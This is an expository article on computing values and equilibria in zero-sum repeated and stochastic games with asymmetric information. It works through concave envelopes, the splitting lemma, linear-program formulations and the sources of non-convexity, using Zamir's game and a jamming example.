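# Computing values and equilibria in stochastic games with asymmetric information: non-convexity and approximation

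## Games with a hidden state that one player knows

In a repeated game with incomplete information, the same players play the same game many times, and at least one of them does not know exactly which game it is. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler founded the theory in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Their central case has two players with opposite interests, only one of whom knows the payoffs. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* gives the examples of firms that do not know their rivals' production costs and traders who bargain over an asset whose final value they know only imperfectly.

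The informed player wants to use the information, but the opponent sees all of that player's moves and can learn the hidden state from them. To play well, the informed player must decide how much to reveal, and this decision also makes the game's value and equilibria hard to compute.

### Matrix games and their value

Games with a hidden state are built from zero-sum matrix games. Player 1 picks a row i of a matrix A, player 2 simultaneously picks a column j, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry A(i, j). Both players may randomise. If player 1 chooses rows with probabilities x and player 2 chooses columns with probabilities y, the expected payment is xAy.

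Player 1 chooses x to maximize their worst-case payoff, and player 2 chooses y to minimize the payoff from player 1's best reply. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, these two payoffs are equal, and their common amount is called the value of the game. Player 1 can guarantee at least this value, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more.

A linear program finds the value. Such a program optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Against a fixed x, player 2 does as well with a single column as with any mixture, so player 1 needs only to raise a floor z that no column can undercut:

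maximise z, subject to z ≤ Σᵢ xᵢA(i, j) for every column j, with all xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

For the two-by-two matrix with 1/2 in the top left and bottom right corners and 0 elsewhere, the constraints are z ≤ x₁/2 and z ≤ x₂/2. The best choice is therefore x₁ = x₂ = 1/2, and the value is 1/4.

### Stochastic games and hidden states

In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) let the matrix change during play. In Raghavan's description, the players have a list of matrices and start at one of them. They play it, player 2 pays, and the game moves to another matrix with a probability that depends on the current matrix and both players' choices. The current matrix is the state. Shapley assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1, but *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped this assumption. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) call Shapley's model the first general dynamic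 model of a game. Shapley also proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which the players' choices depend on the current state, not on how play reached it.

In Shapley's model, both players see the state before they move. Adding signals makes it possible to model a hidden state. In Renault's general definition, each player receives a private signal at the start, which may reveal much or little about the state. After every stage, each player receives another private signal, with probabilities that depend on the state and the actions. Renault keeps the state fixed. *Zero-sum repeated games* (2013) treats games in which an unobserved state also changes from stage to stage.

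### The basic model

Aumann and Maschler's model fixes the state for good and gives all the private information to player 1.

1. Chance selects one of K matrices of the same size, matrix k with probability p(k). Both players know the matrices and the probabilities p, the prior.
2. Player 1 learns which matrix it is. Player 2 does not.
3. At every stage player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column, simultaneously, and the entry of the selected matrix is player 1's payoff for that stage.
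4. Both players see the row and the column. Neither sees the payoff, though player 1, who knows the matrix, can work it out.

Player 2 is not shown the payoffs because they would soon let player 2 work out the state, as Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) remark in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*. This rule also fits some real conflicts. In *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, Li and Shamma (2017) mention an attacker jamming a wireless sensor network, who may observe which channel the network uses but cannot measure how much data gets through.

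A strategy for player 1 gives a probability distribution over rows for each combination of state and past actions, while player 2's strategy can depend only on past actions. The payoff of the whole game can be the sum or average of the stage payoffs over N stages, a discounted sum in which stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), or the long-run average of an endless game. The N-stage and discounted games always have a value. The endless game also has one when only one player has private information, and Gilpin and Sandholm recall that this value is the limit of the values of the N-stage averaged games as N grows and of the discounted games as λ shrinks to zero. With other long-run payoffs, a value may not exist. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) constructs a one-sided game, with players who move in turn, that has no value even though no finite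 number of stages affects its payoff.

Renault introduced a version of the model in which the state changes over time as a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) describes this version as one where player 1 learns the new state at every stage, while player 2 knows only the initial distribution and the transition probabilities.

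### What an action gives away

Player 2 starts from the prior and revises it after each row that player 1 plays. Write x(a|k) for the probability that player 1 plays row a in state k. After seeing a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

p′(k) = p(k)·x(a|k) / Σⱼ p(j)·x(a|j).

The numerator is the chance that the state is k and the row is a. The denominator is the chance of row a overall.

Consider this game, which Gilpin and Sandholm take from Shmuel Zamir. States A and B each have probability 1/2.

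| | A: Left | A: Middle | A: Right | B: Left | B: Middle | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose player 2's prior belief in state A is 1/2. Before the first stage, player 1 randomly picks a row to play forever, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. If player 2 sees Top, the belief in state A becomes (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4. If player 2 sees Bottom, it becomes 1/4. Each row has an overall probability of 1/2, so the average of the two new beliefs is 1/2, the same as the prior. In general, the expected value of the updated belief equals the prior.

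The calculation used the lottery's odds, which player 2 never sees. The same Top would have moved the belief to 1 if player 1 had planned to play Top only in state A, and would have left it at 1/2 if player 1 had tossed a fair coin in both states. As Renault stresses, player 2 needs to know player 1's strategy to track the beliefs.

Player 1 wants a guarantee against the most dangerous opponent, one who knows player 1's strategy, and can compute that opponent's belief exactly. Player 2 wants a guarantee against every strategy of player 1, so it cannot rely on a belief that assumes a particular one. In the discounted game, Li and Shamma therefore have player 2 track, for each state, the loss it would have incurred so far if that state were the true one. When both players have private information, both face this problem, since opponents such as attackers and defenders do not tell each other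 their strategies. *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies* (2020) points out that neither player then has full access to the pair of beliefs. Later methods instead use an occupancy state, the joint distribution of the hidden state and both private histories.

### The average game

If player 1 ignores the private information and uses the same action probabilities in every state, x(a|k) cancels out of Bayes' rule and player 2's belief never changes. This is called non-revealing play. Expected payoffs are then averages over the states, so the players are in effect playing a single matrix game, the average game Σₖ p(k)Gᵏ, where Gᵏ is the payoff matrix for state k. Its value v(p) is what player 1 can guarantee at each stage without revealing anything, and one small linear program computes it for any given p. A completely revealing strategy instead lets player 2 deduce the state.

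Whether player 1 does better by using the information or by hiding it depends on the matrices. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two columns. In state A the payoff is 1 for Top and Left and 0 otherwise, and in state B it is 1 for Bottom and Right and 0 otherwise. A greedy player 1 plays Top in A and Bottom in B. At the first stage player 2 must choose a column without knowing the state, so the expected payoff is 1/2. From the second stage on, player 2 knows the state and chooses the column that gives a payoff of 0. The average game is the matrix with two halves solved above, so non-revealing play earns 1/4 at every stage. Both plans earn 1/2 in total over two stages, but over ten stages the greedy plan still earns 1/2 while non-revealing play earns 2.5. In the long run, non-revealing play is optimal.

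If each 1 becomes −1, Player 1 can play Bottom in A and Top in B. This reveals the state completely but guarantees a payoff of 0 at every stage, the highest these matrices allow. Non-revealing play would lose 1/4 per stage.

In Zamir's game, player 1 gets 0 by revealing either nothing or everything about the state. The average game at p = 1/2 has a column of zeros, so v(1/2) = 0. If player 2 knows the state, playing Middle in A and Left in B also holds player 1 to 0. Partial revelation is worth 1 per stage. When the lottery produces Top, the belief in A rises to 3/4 and the top row of the average game is 3, 1, 1, so player 1 gets at least 1. The case of Bottom is symmetric. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the value of the infinitely repeated game is the concave envelope of v, the smallest concave function nowhere below v.

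### Convex and concave

A function is concave if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph, and convex if the segment never passes below it. A linear function is both. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The three games show that v can be concave, convex or neither. With p now the probability of state A, the first two-column game has v(p) = p(1 − p), which is concave. Reversing the signs gives v(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex. In Zamir's game, v(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. Its graph is shaped like the letter M, with peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, so it is neither concave nor convex.

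The distinction matters because most optimisation algorithms are local, meaning they improve the current point by small steps and stop when no small step helps. When the task is to maximise a concave function over a convex set, any local optimum is also a global one. If some distant point were better, the function's graph between the two points would lie on or above a rising straight line, so a small step towards the better point would be an improvement. The same holds for minimising a convex function over a convex set, and both tasks count as convex problems.

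The argument fails for the M-shaped graph of v in Zamir's game. Adding 1 to every entry of state A's matrix adds p to v(p), which raises the peaks to 1.25 and 1.75. A search for the highest point that starts at p = 0.1 and moves uphill in small steps stops at the lower peak, because every small step from there leads down. Finding the higher peak requires searching beyond nearby points, and with K states the search space has K − 1 dimensions.

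The value of the full N-stage game, with player 1 informed, is always concave in the prior, although v need not be. Against any fixed strategy of player 2, the most player 1 can get in state k is some number ℓ(k), so player 1's best expected payoff is Σₖ p(k)ℓ(k), which is linear in p. Player 2 picks the strategy that minimises this payoff, and the minimum of a family of linear functions is concave. In *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019), the informed player is the minimiser, so the value is convex in the belief.

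### The sequence form and its size

One can always avoid non-convexity in a game with finitely many stages if it has perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets past actions or information. The obvious way to describe a strategy, listing action probabilities separately for each situation a player can recognise, leads to non-convexity, as Farina (2024) explains in *Foundations of extensive-form games*. The probability of reaching a given end of the game is the product of the probabilities along the path. If player 1 takes one action with probability 0.1 and a later one on the same path with probability 0.8, the payoff at the end carries the weight 0.1 × 0.8. When both probabilities are unknowns, the expected payoff contains a product of variables and is not convex.

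The sequence form stores the product of the probabilities as a single variable. It has one variable for the whole sequence of two actions, here 0.08, and another for the alternative continuation, here 0.02. The only requirement is that continuations add up to the sequence they continue, 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, which is a linear constraint. Dividing 0.08 by 0.1 recovers the original 0.8. Each player's expected payoff is now linear in that player's own variables. The problem becomes a maximisation with player 2's minimisation nested inside it. Every linear minimisation has a dual, which is a maximisation with the same optimal value, so replacing player 2's minimisation with its dual gives a single linear program. *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) works this through for a three-card version of poker. Listing every complete plan for that game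 produces a matrix of 27 rows and 64 columns, while the sequence form needs 12 variables for each player.

The N-stage game with a hidden state can be solved as a linear program, but the program grows with the game tree, which has a branch for every possible history. Li and Shamma make it smaller by showing that both players can ignore player 2's past columns, which give no information about the state. Their program for player 1 still has a variable for each state and each sequence of rows up to length N. With two states and two rows, that makes 4,094 variables for 10 stages, about 4.2 million for 20 and about 4.3 billion for 30. The program is larger still if the state changes during the game, because the history of states branches as well. For that case, *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) reduces the program's size from the order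 of |K|^N·|A|^N·|B|^N to |K|^N·|A|^N·|B|, where |K|, |A| and |B| are the numbers of states, rows and columns. With two of each and 10 stages, the size falls from about a billion to about two million, but it is still exponential in N.

Beliefs offer a way around the growth. Player 1 can discard the history and keep only K probabilities, however long the game has run, and the value with N stages to go follows from the value with N − 1:

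V_N(p) = max over x, min over y of [expected stage payoff + Σₐ P(a)·V_{N−1}(belief after a)].

Here P(a) is the overall probability of row a. The memory no longer grows, but the unknown is now a function over a continuum of beliefs, and its argument is again the product of the old belief and the strategy, divided by P(a). For the infinite-horizon discounted game, Li and Shamma describe computing the value and both players' optimal strategies as non-convex. The difficulty can appear as a linear program too large to write down or as a compact non-convex problem.

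## Where the non-convexity comes from when one player is informed

Each time player 1 uses private information, player 2's belief changes, and a probability cannot keep changing by large amounts forever. Aumann and Maschler used this limit to show that the infinitely repeated game with prior p has value cav v(p), where cav v is the concave envelope of the average game's value v. Renault calls this a uniform value because, for any small ε > 0, each player has a strategy that works in every sufficiently long game without knowing its length. Player 1's strategy secures an average payoff of at least cav v(p) − ε, and player 2's keeps the average at or below cav v(p) + ε.

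The proof has one half for each player. Player 1's half shows what an algorithm has to search for, and the non-convexity comes from that search.

### Player 1's guarantee

Player 1 can spread player 2's belief in any way that keeps its average at the prior. Suppose p is a weighted average of beliefs pₛ with weights λₛ. In state k, player 1 draws a signal s with probability

x(s|k) = λₛ·pₛ(k) / p(k).

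Signal s then has overall probability λₛ, and by Bayes' rule the belief after it is pₛ. This result is called the splitting lemma. In Zamir's game, the prior is 1/2, the target beliefs are 3/4 and 1/4, and each has weight 1/2. The formula therefore gives the first signal probability (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4 in state A, as in the earlier calculation.

After drawing s, player 1 plays the same optimal mixture for the average game at pₛ at every stage, whatever the state. Even if player 2 learns s, she learns nothing more about the state from the rows played, so player 1 gets at least v(pₛ) on average at each stage. The plan therefore guarantees player 1 Σₛ λₛv(pₛ). The largest such sum over all splittings of p is cav v(p), because the concave envelope at p is the largest weighted average of values of v at points that average to p.

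### Player 2's guarantee

Suppose for now that player 2 knows player 1's strategy and can compute the current belief pₜ. At every stage, player 2 plays an optimal mixed strategy in the average game at pₜ. If player 1 plays the same way in every state, the stage payoff is then at most v(pₜ). To get more, player 1 must play differently in different states, which changes the belief. Renault's proof shows that the expected change in the belief equals the expected distance between the row probabilities in the true state and their average over the states. The stage payoff is therefore at most v(pₜ) plus M times the expected change in the belief, where M is the largest absolute value of any payoff.

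The total movement has a limit. Since the expected belief tomorrow is the belief today, the expected squared changes in the probability of state k add up to at most p(k)(1 − p(k)), however many stages there are. The average absolute change over T stages is then at most √(p(k)(1 − p(k)))/√T. The beliefs also average to p, so the expected value of v(pₜ) cannot exceed cav v(p). Writing V_T for the value of the total payoff over T stages, these bounds combine into

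cav v(p) ≤ V_T(p)/T ≤ cav v(p) + M·Σₖ √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T.

With two equally likely states, the sum of square roots is 1. The largest payoff in Zamir's game is 4, so the value per stage is at most 1.4 over 100 stages and at most 1.04 over 10,000. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) explains the limit intuitively by noting that the belief converges, player 1 in effect stops revealing information, and the stage payoff approaches v at the limiting belief. If the state keeps changing, player 1 has new information at every stage and the belief need not converge.

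The bound on V_T holds even though player 2 does not know player 1's strategy, because a finite game has a value and player 2 can secure it without that knowledge. In the infinite game, player 2 can play an optimal strategy for T stages, forget the history, and repeat, which keeps the average payoff at or below V_T(p)/T.

Player 2 also has a more direct strategy, based on David Blackwell's theory of games with vector payoffs. Player 2 takes a plane that touches cav v at p from above and, for each state k, finds the plane's height l(k) at the belief that gives k probability 1. Player 2 then plays so that, for every k, the average payoff computed from state k's matrix ends up no higher than l(k). The average of these bounds under the prior is cav v(p). In Zamir's game at p = 1/2, the plane is a horizontal line and both bounds are 1.

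### The three curves

Let p be the probability of state A. In the two-column game with payoffs of 1, the average matrix has p in the top left corner, 1 − p in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If player 1 plays Top with probability x, the expected payoff is px against Left and (1 − p)(1 − x) against Right. These are equal at x = 1 − p, which gives the value v(p) = p(1 − p). This function is concave, so it equals its concave envelope, and any splitting of p lowers the expected value.

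Reversing the signs gives v(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative between them, so the envelope is zero everywhere. Player 1 attains it by splitting the prior between p = 0 and p = 1, which reveals the state.

In Zamir's average game, the payoff is 4p in the Left column and 4 − 4p in the Middle column, whichever row player 1 chooses. In the Right column it is 4p − 2 for Top and 2 − 4p for Bottom, so player 1 can get |4p − 2| there. Player 2 picks the column with the lowest payoff, which gives the M-shaped curve v(p) = min(4p, 4 − 4p, |4p − 2|).

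The envelope rises along 4p to height 1 at p = 1/4, stays flat over the dip between the two peaks until p = 3/4, and then falls along 4 − 4p. The next table lists the long-run payoff per stage at p = 1/2 under three levels of revelation.

| Average game's value | Reveal nothing | Split to 1/4 and 3/4 | Reveal everything | cav v(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 1/4 | 3/16 | 0 | 1/4 |
| −p(1 − p) | −1/4 | −3/16 | 0 | 0 |
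| min(4p, 4 − 4p, \|4p − 2\|) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

How much player 1 should reveal depends on the prior as well as the matrices. In Zamir's game with a prior of 0.4, player 1 still aims for the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4, now with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and earns 1 instead of v(0.4) = 0.4. With a prior of 1/4 or less, or 3/4 or more, v equals its envelope, so player 1 should reveal nothing.

### The splitting problem as a program

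With two states one can draw the curve and see the envelope. For the general case Gilpin and Sandholm wrote the search for a splitting as an optimisation problem, which they call P1. A belief over K states has K − 1 free coordinates, and the height of v adds one more, so the graph of v lies in K dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in K dimensions is a weighted average of at most K + 1 points of the set. Player 1 therefore never needs more than K + 1 signals:

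maximise Σᵢ αᵢv(pᵢ) over i = 1, …, K + 1,

subject to Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ = p, where each pᵢ is a belief and the weights αᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1.

K signals are in fact enough, because the point sought lies on the boundary of the hull. Two beliefs were enough in each two-state example. P1 has (K + 1)² unknowns if we count every entry of every belief, or 9 for two states and 121 for ten.

Gilpin and Sandholm give two reasons why P1 is hard for standard methods. Its objective contains v(pᵢ), which has no ready formula and takes a linear program to evaluate, and its constraint multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown beliefs. They describe this constraint as non-convex. The products, however, come only from the choice of variables. Let

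wᵢ(k) = αᵢ·pᵢ(k),

the joint probability of signal i and state k. The constraint becomes Σᵢ wᵢ(k) = p(k) for every k, with all wᵢ(k) ≥ 0, which is linear. The old variables are easy to recover, since αᵢ is the sum of wᵢ(k) over the states and pᵢ is wᵢ divided by that sum.

The objective also simplifies, because multiplying every entry of a matrix by a non-negative number multiplies the value of the matrix game by the same number. So αᵢv(pᵢ) is the value of the matrix Σₖ wᵢ(k)Gᵏ, written v(wᵢ), and player 1 maximises Σᵢ v(wᵢ) over a convex set. This problem is convex whenever v is concave, but then player 1 has no reason to split the belief. The objective is therefore not concave when splitting helps.

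Zamir's game shows the failure in numbers. There

v(w) = min(4w(A), 4w(B), 2|w(A) − w(B)|).

At p = 1/2, an optimal solution uses two signals, w₁ = (3/8, 1/8) and w₂ = (1/8, 3/8). Each contributes 1/2, so the objective is 1. Swapping the two signals gives another optimal solution. Halfway between these solutions, both signals have weights (1/4, 1/4) and the objective is 0. The objective is therefore not concave, because a concave function that equals 1 at two points is at least 1 everywhere between them.

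A local search can therefore stop at a poor plan. Suppose the prior is 0.4 and the search starts with all three of P1's beliefs at 0.4 and all three weights positive. Small changes leave every belief between 1/4 and 1/2, where v(p) = 2 − 4p is linear, so the weighted sum of v stays at 0.4, although the optimum is 1. The search must move at least one belief past 1/2 before the sum improves. The problem becomes linear if one fixes a list of candidate beliefs beforehand and optimises only the weights, and Gilpin and Sandholm's grid algorithm builds on this fact. A non-convex formulation does not by itself prove that the exact problem is hard.

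### The product requirement

The function v still hides a choice, because player 1 picks row probabilities xᵢ after each signal i. Writing that choice out locates the cause of the non-convexity. Let zᵢ(k, a) be the joint probability of signal i, state k and row a. Against column j, signal i contributes

Σₖ Σₐ zᵢ(k, a)·Gᵏ(a, j),

which is linear in z. Player 2 chooses the column that makes this sum smallest, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. In these variables the objective is concave and the prior imposes only linear constraints. One requirement remains: player 1 must use the same row probabilities in every state after signal i, so

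zᵢ(k, a) = wᵢ(k)·xᵢ(a).

Each table of joint weights must be the product of a column of state weights and a row of action probabilities. The set of such tables is not convex. For example, a table with all its weight on state A and Top factors this way, and so does a table with all its weight on state B and Bottom. Their average puts weight 1/2 on each of these two pairs, so the action reveals the state and the table does not factor.

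The requirement comes from the length of the game. If player 1's choice of rows still depended on the state after the signal, it would reveal more about the state and the belief would change again. The belief eventually settles, and the long-run average payoff depends only on what player 1 can earn after that.

Without the product requirement a single table z is enough, because the rows can then depend on the state directly. The problem becomes

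maximise ℓ, subject to Σₖ Σₐ z(k, a)·Gᵏ(a, j) ≥ ℓ for every column j, Σₐ z(k, a) = p(k) for every state k, and all z(k, a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, and its optimum is V₁(p), the value of the game played once. Ponssard and Sorin, in *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, obtained the program by the same change of variables, in a form that also allows player 2 to have private information.

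At p = 1/2, the first two-column game has a one-shot value of 1/2 and a long-run value of 1/4 per stage. With the signs reversed, both values are 0, because player 1 loses nothing by fully revealing the state. In Zamir's game, the one-shot value is 2, twice the long-run value. Player 1 achieves it by playing Top in state A and Bottom in state B, which gives an average payoff of 2 in every column.

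Ponssard and Sorin also explain why the two kinds of value have different shapes. In the one-shot program, the prior appears only on the right-hand side of the constraints, so the value is a concave function of the prior made of finitely many linear pieces. In the program for the average game, the prior multiplies the row probabilities inside the constraints, and no change of variables isolates it as long as player 1 must play the same way in every state. So v can be curved, as p(1 − p) is, and can also be convex.

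### Games with a last stage or a discount

When a game has a last stage, player 1 can go on using the information until the end, and the product requirement never applies. The recursion over beliefs looked non-convex because its argument was a product of belief and strategy, divided by the probability of the row. The joint weights z(k, a) = p(k)·x(a|k) remove that difficulty too. Extend V_{N−1} to unnormalised weights as before, so that V_{N−1}(z(·, a)) stands for the probability of row a times the value at the belief after a. The division in Bayes' rule then cancels:

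V_N(p) = max over z, min over y of [Σ z(k, a)·Gᵏ(a, b)·y(b) + Σₐ V_{N−1}(z(·, a))],

where the first sum runs over states, rows and columns, and Σₐ z(k, a) = p(k).

Li and Shamma use the same cancellation to derive their linear program. Since V_{N−1} is concave, so is its extension, and the bracket is concave in z, over which player 1 maximises, and linear in y, over which player 2 minimises. Each stage is therefore a convex problem with a saddle point.

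This structure still holds when the state changes during play, provided player 1 always observes it. The transition probabilities map the weights z(·, a) linearly to the next stage's weights, which preserves concavity. The linear program in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* has one table of joint weights for each sequence of past rows. Its constraints require the weights in each table to add up to the amounts determined by the previous table and the transition probabilities.

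Other games with one informed player share these properties. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) studies games on a graph in which the pursuer cannot see the evader's position. With a fixed number of moves, the value is again piecewise linear, and linear programs find the optimal one-step strategies. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a model and an algorithm that Horák and colleagues published in 2017 for infinite-horizon discounted games in which the informed player sees everything except the opponent's current action. If the function used for the value of future play is concave and piecewise linear, a linear program solves the stage game at any belief.

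The difficulty in these games is the number of linear pieces. In the first two-column game, V₁(p) = min(p, 1 − p) has two pieces, and solving the recursion once more gives

V₂(p) = min(2p, (1 + p)/2, (2 − p)/2, 2 − 2p),

which has four. At p = 1/2 two stages are worth 3/4. Player 1 hides the state at the first stage for 1/4 and uses it at the last stage for 1/2, which beats both hiding throughout and revealing at once. The value per stage falls from 1/2 to 3/8 and tends to 1/4 as the game grows longer. Over all priors it tends to p(1 − p), a curve with no straight part, so the number of pieces must grow without bound.

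The envelope cav v is concave, and the non-convexity lies in the search for a splitting that attains it. The values of the finite games approach cav v(p) and can be found by solving convex problems of growing size, while P1 describes the limit in one small non-convex problem.

Li and Shamma's example of a network under attack shows how gradually an informed player can reveal its information in a short game. The network has one channel of capacity 3 and one of capacity 1, and only the network knows which is which. At each stage it sends through one channel, while the attacker either blocks a channel, for a penalty of 1, or just watches. The network's payoff is the capacity it gets through plus the attacker's penalty. With equal priors, hiding the information earns 2 per stage, or 6 over three stages, while the optimal strategy earns 6.57. At the first stage, this strategy uses the better channel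 with probability only about 0.64. If channel 1 is the better one and the network used it at the first stage, the probability of using it again at the second falls to 0.56. At the last stage the network uses channel 1 for certain, unless it used that channel at both earlier stages. A linear program with 35 variables finds this strategy.

The discounted game has the same structure but no last stage. Its value is concave in the belief and satisfies the recursion with the same function on both sides, weighting the current payoff by λ and the future by 1 − λ. Li and Shamma describe computing this value as a non-convex problem and cite Gilpin and Sandholm, but P1 applies to the infinite-horizon game with average payoffs. The discounted recursion is a concave-linear saddle problem at every belief, and Li and Shamma's own approximations, which end the game after N stages, are linear programs.

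Cutting the game off after N stages changes its value by at most (1 − λ)^N times the value's largest absolute size. At λ = 0.7, the rate in Li and Shamma's network example, four stages bring the error below 1 per cent of that size. At λ = 0.05 the same accuracy takes 90 stages, and with two rows there are more than 10²⁷ sequences of row choices of that length. A lower λ, which means more patient players, also makes strategies harder to approximate. The strategies that Li and Shamma compute from the shortened game can lose up to 2(1 − λ)/λ times the error in the value, which is about 0.9 times at λ = 0.7 and 38 times at λ = 0.05.

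### Other long-run payoffs

Changing finitely many stages does not affect the long-run average, whereas the discounted sum gives the early stages the most weight. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, published by Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan in December 2025, replaces the average with any bounded payoff on infinite plays that stays the same when finitely many actions change. A research team's payoff might depend, for example, on whether the frequency of breakthroughs passes a threshold. The paper proves that the most player 1 can guarantee is again cav v(p), where v(p) is now the value of the infinite game in which neither player learns the state. Player 1 still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. But v(p) is no longer the value of a small matrix game, and the paper leaves open which other payoffs allow a simple way to compute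 it.

In their proof, player 2 replies to each strategy of player 1 by playing a nearly optimal strategy for the current belief until that belief has moved by a set amount, then starting again from the new belief. Since beliefs converge, player 2 restarts only finitely often, and play before the last restart does not affect the payoff. Player 2 must know player 1's strategy to reply this way. With average payoffs, player 2 could avoid this requirement by tracking a running payoff for each state and keeping it under a ceiling, but a general payoff on infinite plays has no stage payoffs to track.

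An example shows that the loss can occur. The players take turns choosing left or right. The payoffs to player 1 are as follows.

| How the play goes | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 chooses left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 chooses left finitely often, player 1 infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Both choose left only finitely often | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of state 1. If nobody knows the state, the three rows are worth 2 − 3p, 1 − 3p and 0. The game's value v(p) is 1 − 3p up to p = 1/3, 0 from there to p = 2/3, and 2 − 3p beyond that. At p = 1/2, player 1's best splitting leads to the beliefs 0 and 2/3 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. Player 1 then secures 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4, which is cav v(1/2).

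Player 2 has no single strategy that holds player 1 to that amount. If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, player 1 can play right for a long time and then predict, with little chance of error, whether player 2 would play left infinitely often if player 1 kept playing right. If so, player 1 keeps playing right in both states and gets (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 on average. If not, player 1 keeps playing right in state 1 and switches to left for good in state 2. This gives 0 in state 1 and at least 1 in state 2, so the average is again at least 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to exactly 1/2 by always playing left.

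So player 1 can guarantee at least 1/4, but player 2 can only hold the payoff to 1/2, and the game therefore has no value. The concave envelope still gives what player 1 can guarantee, but no longer what player 2 can. The gap remains when the payoff depends on whether each player chooses left in more than a tenth of their moves, so it is not caused by actions too rare to affect a long-run frequency.

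## What changes when both players hold private information

When only player 1 has private information, player 2's belief depends on player 1's strategy alone, and using the joint weights p(k)·x(a|k) as variables makes each stage a convex problem. When player 2 also has private information, the rest of the game depends on the product of the two strategies, and a change of variables can absorb only one of them. The sequence form still gives a linear program for any fixed number of stages, but it needs variables for every private history, and a smaller formulation is hard to find.

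### The game and its occupancy state

The general model is the zero-sum partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. It has finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations, a fixed number of stages, and a starting distribution over states. At each stage the players simultaneously choose actions a₁ and a₂. If the state is s, player 2 pays player 1 r(s, a₁, a₂). The state then becomes s′, player 1 privately observes z₁ and player 2 privately observes z₂, with probability P(s′, z₁, z₂ | s, a₁, a₂). Aumann and Maschler's model is the special case in which the state never changes, player 1 learns it at the start, and each later observation is the opponent's action.

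A player's private history, h₁ or h₂, lists that player's own past actions and observations. A decision rule d₁(a₁|h₁) gives the probability that player 1 takes action a₁ after history h₁. Player 1's expected payoff depends on player 1's own history and also on what player 2 has seen and will do. The occupancy state σ(s, h₁, h₂) provides the information missing from player 1's history. It is the joint probability of the hidden state and the two private histories, given all the decision rules used so far.

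Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, use a distribution over the two players' histories and leave out the state s, since the two histories together determine the probabilities of the states. They prove that this distribution is enough to compute the value of the remaining stages, so that value is the same after any two pasts that lead to the same distribution.

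After one more stage, the occupancy state is

σ′(s′, (h₁, a₁, z₁), (h₂, a₂, z₂)) = d₁(a₁|h₁)·d₂(a₂|h₂)·Σₛ σ(s, h₁, h₂)·P(s′, z₁, z₂ | s, a₁, a₂).

The right-hand side contains the product of the two decision rules, so it is linear in either rule when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Suppose each player has only one history so far. If they play Top and Left, the occupancy state puts probability 1 on (Top, Left), and if they play Bottom and Right, it puts probability 1 on (Bottom, Right). Averaging these two occupancy states puts 1/2 on each of those pairs. Averaging the decision rules instead makes each player independently choose each action with probability 1/2, which puts 1/4 on each of the four possible pairs.

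The product complicates the value of future play, which is a nonlinear function of σ′. It does not complicate the stage payoff, since the expected payoff xAy of an ordinary matrix game also contains a product.

### Concave in one direction, convex in the other

One can split any occupancy state into player 1's marginal m₁(h₁), the total probability of history h₁, and a conditional c₁(h₂|h₁), the probability of player 2's history h₂ when player 1 has seen h₁. One can also split it the other way, into m₂ and c₂. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers proved that the value V is concave in m₁ when c₁ is fixed, and convex in m₂ when c₂ is fixed.

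To prove the first half, fix player 2's decision rules for all remaining stages. A player 1 with history h₁ then faces a one-player decision problem, because c₁ gives the probabilities of player 2's histories and the fixed rules determine what player 2 does after each. Let ν(h₁) be the most that player 1 can earn from there. This number depends on c₁ and on player 2's rules, but not on how likely h₁ was. Player 1 can optimise separately after each history, so the best reply earns

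Σ m₁(h₁)·ν(h₁),

which is linear in m₁. Player 2 picks the rules that make this sum smallest, so V is concave in m₁ for the same reason that the value was concave in the prior when only player 1 was informed. Exchanging the players proves the second half, and the minimax theorem guarantees that both calculations arrive at the same V. Wiggers and colleagues point out that game theorists already knew such results for repeated games with a fixed state. Their theorem also covers states that change during play.

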